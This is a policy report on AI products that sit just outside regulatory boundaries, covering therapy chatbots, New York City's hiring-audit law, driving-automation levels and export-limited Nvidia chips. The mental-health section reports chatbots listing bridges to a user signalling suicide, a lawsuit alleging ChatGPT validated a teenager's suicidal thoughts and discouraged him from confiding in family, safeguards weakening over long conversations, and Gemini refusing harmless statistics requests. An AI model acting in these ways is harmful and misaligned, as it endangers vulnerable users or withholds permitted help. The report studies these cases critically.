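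The Department of Health and Human Services says that the FDA has not authorised any generative AI device. The July 2026 column *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes an apparent exception, a diabetes app from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In that app, a language model talks to the patient, but a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose. That design would not work for a therapy chatbot, because the chatbot's conversation with the patient is the treatment.

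The FDA has made it easier to operate inside the boundary without changing it. Its TEMPO pilot lets chosen companies offer devices without prior authorisation while they collect data on how patients fare. MedTech Dive reports that one of them, London-based Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent overseen by a clinician. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, the service is open only to people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for those over 65, who have clinically significant depression or anxiety and take part in a related payment scheme.

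### Woebot

Woebot, a chatbot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, guided people through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Staff wrote its replies in advance and the software chose among them, so it could not improvise a dangerous answer, but its conversation was limited. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, and two colleagues had tested it in a trial of 70 students, half of whom received an electronic book about depression instead. After two weeks, the Woebot group's depression scores had improved more than the other group's, with a moderate effect.

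In 2021 the FDA gave a Woebot product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which offers a company closer contact with reviewers but does not replace authorisation. The company never obtained authorisation. In April 2025 it told users that it would retire the app on 30 June (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and said this had been a problem even before the company began working out how to add generative AI, according to Aguilar (2025) in the health news outlet STAT.

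The app had run for eight years without authorisation, so her explanation does not mean that regulation simply shut down the careful product and left the careless ones. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* includes a notice that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the company's products for adults, adolescents or new mothers. The FDA's requirements applied because the company wanted to be able to claim that its product treated a disorder. A blog post, *The Woebot Obituary*, reports that Darcy also said newer conversational AI had hastened the closure, and puts the number of people who had used the app at 1.5 million.

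### How many people confide in general chatbots

A researcher told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that nearly a quarter of the language model users in one survey had used a model for mental health. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. Of these, 13.1 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous, which would be about 5.4 million people nationally. The share was 22.2 per cent among those aged 18 to 21. More than nine in ten of those who had asked found the advice helpful, though people can find bad advice helpful.

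Therapy-like conversations are a small part of what chatbots do. Steptoe cites a Harvard Business Review ranking that put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI in 2025, but the ranking drew on online posts, and people may post more about emotional conversations than about routine uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified a large sample of real messages and found that only 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. At about 2.5 billion messages a day, that is still nearly 50 million a day.

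In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to 1.2 million people a week. A product outside the device rules therefore now handles more such conversations than any authorised mental health device could. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in danger.

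### What trials and tests have found

The best evidence that a generative chatbot can treat mental illness comes from Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College built for that purpose. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

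The researchers measured depression on a scale from 0 to 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22. Heinz and colleagues report the difference as an effect size, which expresses the gap between two groups in units of how much individuals vary. By convention, an effect size of 0.8 is large.

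| Condition | Effect size against the waiting list |
|---|---|
| Depression | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Anxiety | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Eating disorder risk | 0.63 to 0.82 |

These figures come from a statistical model. Dividing the raw gap in depression scores by the spread gives a smaller effect of about 0.6, which would still be a worthwhile benefit from software. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist.

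Two features of the trial limit how far its result generalizes. The comparison group was on a waiting list and knew it was getting no treatment, so the trial cannot separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from that of attention, hope or a conversation with any fluent chatbot. The FDA's advisers said that waiting lists may not be ideal comparison groups for such studies. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot should not have said, such as medical advice. A company serving millions of people could not easily provide that supervision.

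Nobody has run a comparable trial of a purpose-built therapy chatbot against an ordinary one. Researchers have mostly tested general chatbots by sending them messages that a person in crisis might write. Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, used prompts that signalled delusions, suicidal thoughts and other conditions. In one, the writer had just lost a job and asked about tall bridges in New York, and some chatbots listed bridges. Licensed therapists responded appropriately 93 per cent of the time, and leading general models about 80 per cent. Commercial chatbots presented as therapists often did worse than the general models.

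That finding weakens the idea that purpose-built products are the safe category. The commercial therapy bots had no FDA authorisation either, so the test compared two kinds of unregulated product. No authorised generative therapy chatbot exists to compare them with.

A second team led by McBain (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how dangerous a direct answer to each would be. None of the three chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, but they answered questions of intermediate risk inconsistently. Gemini often declined even harmless requests for statistics.

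Single questions are also an easier test than long conversations, which most resemble therapy. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over long conversations. That October it reported that an update had raised the share of responses meeting its own standard in difficult conversations about suicide from 77 to 91 per cent. This improvement came without any device rule, although OpenAI chose both the test and the standard.

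### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that Adam broke its terms of use. Steptoe reports that by July 2026 about a dozen cases over ChatGPT's part in suicides and other mental health harms had been combined before the San Francisco Superior Court. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, agreed to settle claims by several families.

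Public authorities are also using other laws. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its characters posed as psychiatrists and that one supplied an invalid licence number. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots.

Families' lawsuits over suicides do not depend on whether a chatbot is a medical device, since a court can hold a company liable for almost any kind of defective product. But a company becomes liable only after someone has been harmed, and each family has to prove that the chatbot contributed. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so this will be hard to prove even when the transcripts are disturbing.

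### Where Illinois and California draw the line

In August 2025 Illinois banned offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the state's licensing department, told Fortune (2025) that the aim was to make sure only licensed therapists do therapy. Rhode Island followed with a ban in June 2026.

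Illinois defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or "improve" a person's mental health. The word "improve" brings in many wellness apps that don't claim to treat a disorder and so fall outside the FDA's category. The makers of one such app, Ash, blocked users in Illinois and complained to them that the law had shut out specialised apps while the unregulated chatbots legislators were really aiming at could go on doing harm. Ash's makers had an obvious interest in saying so, but they were probably right about the boundary. The law exempts self-help materials that do not "purport to offer" therapy, so there is a good case that the ban doesn't cover a general chatbot that makes no such offer.

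The next gap is therefore likely to involve the word "therapy". A developer could call its product a journal, a coach or a companion and change nothing else. The exemptions for peer support and religious counselling would be less useful to such a developer, because the law describes both as help that people give. The law may have moved Illinois users who lost Ash from a specialised product to a general one, ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have measured what they did.

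California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots based on what they can do. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. They must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

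As worded, the law could well cover ChatGPT, whatever OpenAI calls it. It excludes bots that a company uses only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, and the word "only" makes it difficult to exempt a general assistant. Video game characters are exempt only if they cannot discuss mental health or self-harm, so a developer cannot avoid the law by putting a chatbot that users confide in inside a game.

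California's law covers only chatbots that can form a lasting relationship with a user, so one that kept no memory between conversations might fall outside it. A developer could easily make that change. The chatbot might then be less likely to foster dependence, but it would also have no record that the same person had talked about suicide the day before. The law covers far more products than the FDA does but requires much less of each, and operators do not have to show that their chatbots help anyone.

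### How much of the move the rule explains

People were confiding in general chatbots before Woebot closed. McBain and colleagues surveyed young people in February and March 2025, before Woebot announced its retirement, and estimated that 5.4 million were using chatbots this way. That is more than three times the number of people of all ages who had used Woebot in eight years, so even if every Woebot user had switched to ChatGPT, they would have made up less than a third of the total.

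General chatbots also had large advantages that had nothing to do with the FDA. Many people already had one on their phones for other reasons, often for free. It could discuss the details of a quarrel or a bereavement, while Woebot could only choose among prepared replies. Someone having a bad night who already used ChatGPT had little reason to look for a specialised app, authorised or not.

The rule did not close the market for specialised products either. Three weeks after Woebot shut down, Slingshot AI officially launched Ash and announced more than $50 million in new funding, according to Aguilar's *DeepMind plugs an NIH funding hole & a16z-backed AI therapy goes live* (2025). Ash faced the same federal law as Woebot. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that another therapy app, Yara AI, closed because its co-founder decided it was too dangerous.

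FDA authorisation also does not guarantee that a company will survive. Pear Therapeutics had three authorised prescription apps, two for addiction and one for insomnia, and still went bankrupt in April 2023. Its chief executive blamed insurers for refusing to pay for the apps. Woebot would probably have had the same problem even if it had met the FDA's requirements.

The rule probably had more effect on which products companies chose to build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because nobody wants to be the guinea pig. A company that says its chatbot treats depression has to pay for trials, but without that claim the chatbot can have the same conversations untested, and users may never notice the difference. This gives developers a reason to avoid finding out whether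 their products work, since the evidence is useful mainly for a claim they do not want to make.

Cheaper authorisation might therefore have produced a few tested alternatives without drawing many people away from general chatbots. People did turn to these excluded products instead, but mostly because they were better known and easier to talk to. The FDA's role looks more like neglect, since it concentrated on products whose makers claimed to treat people while far more people sought help from products whose makers made no such claim.

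It is also unclear whether total harm rose. Some people who talk to a chatbot would otherwise have seen a therapist, but many would have had no help at all, and the chatbot's effect on them should be judged against that. The rate of harm per user can't be worked out from lawsuits over terrible individual outcomes or surveys of satisfied users, and the companies that hold the conversations have published only a few figures about them.

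## Rules that apply only when the machine decides: hiring and driving

Some rules apply to a system only if it makes a decision itself or comes close to doing so. They exclude systems that only advise a person, because legislators expect the person to catch the system's mistakes. New York City makes this distinction for software that sorts job applicants, and California makes it for cars that steer themselves. A machine may do the same work in either category, and the company that uses or sells it largely decides how to describe the human's part.

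### New York City's test for hiring tools

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

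The auditor, who must be independent, compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 per cent of the men who apply and 40 per cent of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. American employers watch for ratios below 0.8 because the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, treats them as grounds for a closer look. Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under other laws.

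The statute covers software whose score, classification or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", in the words of the New York City Administrative Code. The agency then wrote a rule to define that phrase. Under New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, an employer meets the test only if it uses a tool's output in one of three ways:

- to rely "solely" on the output, "with no other factors considered";
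- to use it as one of a set of criteria, with the output "weighted more than any other criterion in the set";
- to use it "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making".

Under New York City's rule, a hiring tool substantially assists a recruiter only if it outweighs every other criterion or overrides the recruiter. In ordinary English, the phrase would also cover a tool that helps a recruiter decide whom to call. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) objected that the agency's draft was narrower than the statute. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* made the same complaint and pointed out that employers do not typically use these tools for the final choice. The final version was narrower than the first proposal, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's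 Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), an accountancy society's report on the law.

### How an employer can weigh itself out

In public comments on the draft rule, someone asked the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection about a candidate score based 90 per cent on interviews and 10 per cent on a machine-learning tool. The final rule does not cover the tool unless the employer also uses it to overrule people. That seems reasonable at 10 per cent, but the test gives odd results as the tool's share rises.

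Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 30 and references 30. The employer needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the employer merges the interview and references into a single "human assessment" worth 60 per cent, the tool is no longer the heaviest criterion and the employer can argue that it needs no audit. This relabelling changes neither the software nor any candidate's total.

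Nominal weights can also understate a tool's influence. Suppose a tool counts for 30 per cent and an interviewer's rating for 70, both on a scale of 100. If interviewers give nearly everyone a similar mark, with a typical spread of 5 points, their ratings move the total by about 3.5 points. If the tool's scores have a spread of 20, they move it by about 6. The tool then has more influence than the interviewers on who comes top, despite having less than half their weight.

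*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that two employers could use the same model and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its internal process. An applicant cannot see any of this. The law also puts its duties on employers rather than on the vendors that build most of the tools, so no vendor has to say which of its customers need an audit.

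### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 notices.

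The 373 employers for which the students found no audit were not necessarily all breaking the law. An employer may use no automated tool, or may use one and have decided that the rule does not cover it. It may be waiting for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and kept the result private, or posted it on a page that the students missed. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies. The study's term for this is "null compliance".

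The compliance rate is the number of employers with audits divided by the number the law covers. If the law covered only the 18 employers that posted audits, compliance in the sample would be 100 per cent, but if it covered 200, compliance would be 9 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth, because each employer judges for itself whether it is covered and need not disclose its decision.

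The researchers also wrote to employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but did not use them for New York jobs. These replies come closest to direct evidence of self-exemption, but an employer that uses no tool could truthfully have given the same answer as one that had adjusted its weights.

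The published audits look suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and it did not answer when the researchers asked why.

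An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it. The fine for a continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. The flexible definition gives such an employer a lawful-sounding reason not to publish. One employer in the sample published its audit under a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

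The sample was limited largely to employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students looked only months after enforcement began, when auditors were scarce. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later found 116 public audits by early November 2024. Without the number of covered employers, though, neither count shows what share of them published an audit.

### The state's audit of the city

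Rejected applicants were supposed to report violations. They rarely did, which is unsurprising because they would have had to know that an employer had used a tool and how much weight the employer gave it. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective.

*Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the agency had examined 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential instances. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency.

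The agency had an arrangement with the city's technology office for expert help, but did not consistently use it to decide whether a tool was covered, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The regulator was therefore often in no better position than the students, because it read what employers had posted, while the useful evidence was inside their hiring systems.

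The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could show that a score determines most outcomes, whatever weight the employer gives it on paper. But the agency has not proposed to change the definition. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules it plans to amend up to June 2027, includes new rules on hidden fees and subscriptions in the same chapter but nothing on hiring tools. The City Council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

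Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had given up the tools altogether. It is unknown how many others kept them but reduced their official weight, which could move them into the excluded category. The effect on applicants is also unknown. An employer that returned to human screening may have become more or less fair, and nobody audits human screening to find out.

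### Adding a person who only nods

A company can also put a person between the software's output and the decision, and give that person little time or reason to disagree. Yew and colleagues call this a "human veneer" and think a maker might use it to argue that its product is not an AI system under the EU AI Act.

The argument that the system only recommends and a person decides looks weak as a way out of the whole Act, because the Act's definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system. The argument is stronger where a rule depends on how much influence the system has, as New York's does. A recruiter with 400 applications and an afternoon to read them will probably follow the ranking, but the employer can truthfully say that a person made every choice.

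Human reviewers may follow a biased machine, although the usual argument for having them is that people notice when a machine is wrong. In a hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to pick candidates for a range of jobs with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When participants had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and had no stake in the outcome, so the figure may not apply to real hiring, though recruiters working under time pressure also have reasons to defer to the machine.

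The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes guarding against over-reliance. Yew and colleagues point out that a company that uses a nominal reviewer to leave the Act's scope also escapes this requirement, which would have made the review meaningful.

### Self-classification under Article 6(3)

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its own listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for a person's assessment.

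Nobody has to approve this conclusion in advance, and Yew and colleagues note that critics of the self-assessment include the legal scholar Sandra Wachter. For hiring, though, the exemption is narrower than it looks because it never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. A program that converts CVs into a standard format could qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks candidates by likely performance almost certainly could not, even if recruiters reviewed the ranking afterwards. New York's rule has no equivalent provision on profiling.

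The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, left Article 6(3) unchanged. The European Commission had proposed to stop requiring providers to register systems they had exempted under that article. The legislature kept registration, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced what a provider must enter. The text in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026) deletes from the form the short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the provider sells the system.

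The public will therefore be able to see that a company has exempted its system, and on which of the four conditions, but not the reasoning. The provider must still write down its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask for it. Unlike New York's law, even the shortened register would let researchers count the companies that have exempted their systems. It would still miss any provider that decided its product was not on the high-risk list at all.

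The Omnibus also postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers use the exemption.

For AI built into products such as machinery, the Omnibus added another distinction based on assistance. A system used solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation, with no bearing on safety, does not count as a safety component. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety does count, despite that exclusion. This limits what a manufacturer can gain by calling a system an assistant.

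Providers can also misclassify their systems by accident. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act's categories and tested it on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven used it while researchers watched, and several of them misclassified their systems because they misunderstood key terms. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident classifying systems alone. Of the other 67 employees, 21 said they had difficulty with particular questions, most often with whether other EU product laws applied.

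Schnitzer and colleagues do not give an overall error rate, so their study cannot show how often companies misclassify systems, or whether they tend to choose too light a category. Some participants were too strict, treating a system as prohibited because they imagined someone misusing it. The study makes it harder to infer bad faith from a wrong classification, since people with no apparent motive to cheat also struggled.

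### How much influence is enough?

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, uses wording that covers more advisory systems. It applies to systems that make a consequential decision, such as one in hiring or lending, or are a "substantial factor" in one. A factor is substantial if it assists in the decision and can alter the outcome. The employer who merged two criteria into one would gain nothing under this test, because a score worth 40 per cent can alter who gets the job.

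Technology companies strongly opposed the law, and the governor had asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025 the legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite it.

Connecticut's version, part of a broad AI law passed in 2026, applies from October 2027. The Washington Legal Foundation describes it as covering tools whose output is a substantial factor "used to materially influence" an employment decision, which is a broader set of tools than New York's law covers. It requires notices to applicants and employees but no bias audits, which is less than New York requires of employers.

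Workday, whose recruitment software many large employers use, has proposed model policies that would cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision, according to Yew and colleagues. A vendor whose product supplies one signal among several could argue that its product is not a controlling factor and so is not covered.

Illinois law largely does not depend on whether the machine makes the decision. Since January 2026, the state's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell employees that they use it. An employer that gives the software less influence is still covered, though the discrimination may be harder to prove.

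### Who is driving?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must constantly watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the car signals. Level 4 cars, such as the robotaxis Waymo runs in several American cities, need no human backup within their operating area. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could, but none exists.

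Driver assistance ends at Level 2, and automated driving begins at Level 3. The boundary depends on the job the manufacturer assigns to the human, so it is a poor measure of what the car can do. A Level 2 system may handle city junctions, while a Level 3 system might work only in slow motorway traffic.

California's autonomous vehicle law covers technology that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring, which in practice means Level 3 and above. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test such a car on public roads. It must have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, train its test drivers, report every collision within ten days, and publish each year how often its drivers had to take over. Selling the car to the public or running it without a driver requires further permits. A Level 2 car needs none of these permits, even if its software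 can complete a whole trip while the driver only watches.

### Why Tesla's system stayed outside

The system Tesla sells as "Full Self-Driving", renamed "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in 2024, can follow a route through city streets, stop at traffic lights and make turns. In letters to the California DMV in late 2020, the company's lawyers described the city-streets feature as Level 2 and said the finished version would be too, because the driver would remain responsible. Tesla could therefore let ordinary customers try the beta version on public roads without the permits its rivals needed to test with trained drivers. For several years it reported no autonomous test miles in the state.

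Tesla's reading fits the wording of the law. Its manuals tell drivers to pay attention at all times, and its cars check whether they do. The company also argues that the system makes driving safer, and publishes figures showing that cars using it travel many more miles between crashes than the national average. Those figures are hard to interpret, because drivers have tended to use the system on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Tesla's cars are newer than the average vehicle.

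Critics answer that a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour is a poor safeguard. A federal investigation that NHTSA closed in April 2024 found some support for this. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's older Autopilot system had allegedly been involved. In 211 of them, the front of the car had hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a part. These drivers had deferred to the machine much as the participants in the hiring experiment did.

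In January 2022, after seeing videos of dangerous driving, the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering whether the system belonged outside the rules. It then challenged the marketing instead of the classification, accusing Tesla that July of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 an administrative judge ruled against Tesla and recommended suspending its licences for 30 days. The DMV gave the company time to correct its marketing, and in February 2026 announced that Tesla had corrected it. A separate California law, in force since 2023, forbids companies to market a driver-assistance feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself.

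The state thus accepted Tesla's legal description of the product and insisted that the advertising match it. Drivers who know that a car is not autonomous may watch the road more carefully. But a system that handles nearly all the driving gives people a reason to stop watching, whatever it is called.

### Counting crashes on both sides of the line

Federal regulators took a different approach to crash reporting in June 2021, when NHTSA issued a standing general order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving either automated driving systems or Level 2 systems. A crash qualified if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a company could argue that its system was off when the crash happened. NHTSA found that in 16 crashes with stationary emergency vehicles and similar hazards, Autopilot had on average given up control less than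 a second before the first impact.

In the first figures, which covered roughly ten months to mid-May 2022, carmakers reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them (70 per cent) from Tesla. Companies reported 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, 62 of them from Waymo. The totals have grown a great deal since, as more cars have the systems and people use them more.

Neither set of numbers shows which kind of system is safer. The order did not require companies to report how many miles each system had driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Suppose one system has 100 crashes in a billion miles and another has 20 in 50 million. The first has five times as many crashes, but its crash rate is one per 10 million miles, a quarter of the second's rate of one per 2.5 million.

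Companies also differ in how they learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send data back over a mobile connection, so the company hears about many crashes automatically. A manufacturer without that connection may learn of a crash only when a customer complains or sues, so its count can be low because it misses crashes. Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets constantly and report minor bumps. Their cars also drive mostly in cities, while drivers have used Level 2 systems mainly on faster roads. More than one company may report the same crash, and NHTSA publishes reports before verifying the details.

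The reporting thresholds also differ between the two categories, and an amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed them for both. A crash involving a Level 2 car is no longer reportable merely because the car had to be towed. It must involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies must also report lesser crashes that cause more than $1,000 of property damage. The change reduced carmakers' paperwork, but it also reduced the crash data collected on Level 2 cars, the lightly regulated category.

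Still, the order gave NHTSA information that California's permit system could not, because the order covered the category that system excluded. Investigators could look for patterns in Tesla's crashes without first proving that the cars were autonomous. By the end of October 2023, after two years of investigation, the agency had enough evidence to press for changes, and that December Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on the driver's attention. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering nearly 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into the wrong lane.

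### When a company crosses the line

Tesla has since entered the covered category in one state and stayed out of it in another. In June 2025 it launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car, and it has reported crashes there as involving an automated driving system. The next month it began offering rides in the San Francisco area with an employee in the driver's seat, and California treats those cars as ordinary vehicles with driver assistance. The two services use closely related software, but their legal status differs because the employee has a different job in each.

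A Texas law passed in 2025 requires companies to obtain state authorisation before they carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Tesla therefore took on new duties when it moved to driverless service, even though Texas had previously required very little of such companies.

Mercedes-Benz has moved the other way. In 2023 it obtained California's permission to sell Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that let drivers look away in slow motorway traffic. In January 2026 it emerged that the company would leave the system out of its updated S-Class and promote a more versatile Level 2 system instead. The reported reasons were weak demand and high costs. Regulation and the prospect of liability when the car is in charge probably added to those costs, but customers also had little reason to pay extra for a feature that worked on few roads and at low speeds. A driver who switches from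 Drive Pilot to a Level 2 system gets a car that does more of the driving, even though its maker has to meet less demanding rules.

Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of non-compliance to its manufacturer, which must report the notice to the DMV. If a Tesla runs a red light with Full Self-Driving engaged, the officer instead tickets the person behind the wheel.

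## Chips designed to fall under export limits

The US limits on exporting AI chips are numerical, so a chipmaker can design a chip that falls just below them. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, has done this repeatedly since 2022 for customers in China, and the government has kept rewriting the limits. This is the clearest record of a product being redesigned to fall outside an AI rule.

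### Two limits that a chip had to reach together

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and most applicants could expect a refusal. The bureau said it imposed the rule because China used such chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance of its citizens.

The rule covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a computing performance score of 4,800. The bureau calculated this score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handled, so a chip could reach the limit with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips, not counting the chip's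 memory.

The data rate matters because no single chip can train a large model. Developers split the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and chips with slow links spend part of their time waiting. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, which excluded many products unlikely to be used to train a leading model. It also let a manufacturer avoid the rule by getting below just one of the limits.

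The limits closely matched Nvidia's A100, which scored 4,992 on computing and 600 GB/s on data rate. In late August 2022, six weeks before the rule came out, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, the newer H100 and any chip that matched the A100 on both measures.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia responded with the A800, which it said had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022. The H800, a version of the H100, followed early in 2023. Both chips kept the full computing speed of the originals, but Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips to 400 GB/s, from 600 in the A100 and 900 in the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used the H800, attributes the lower rate to the export rules.

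The redesign follows the wording of the rule. The rule covered chips that had the higher rate or were "programmable to have" it, so a software setting that customers could reverse would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The rule also counted the combined rate of all a chip's connections except those to memory. An H800's link to the rest of its server can carry about 128 GB/s, which brings its total to 528 GB/s.

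### Dropping the data rate and adding density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the data-rate limit that, according to CSET, Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips to stay under. Any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more on computing, now called total processing performance (TPP), needed a licence however slow its links were. This brought the A800 and H800 under the controls.

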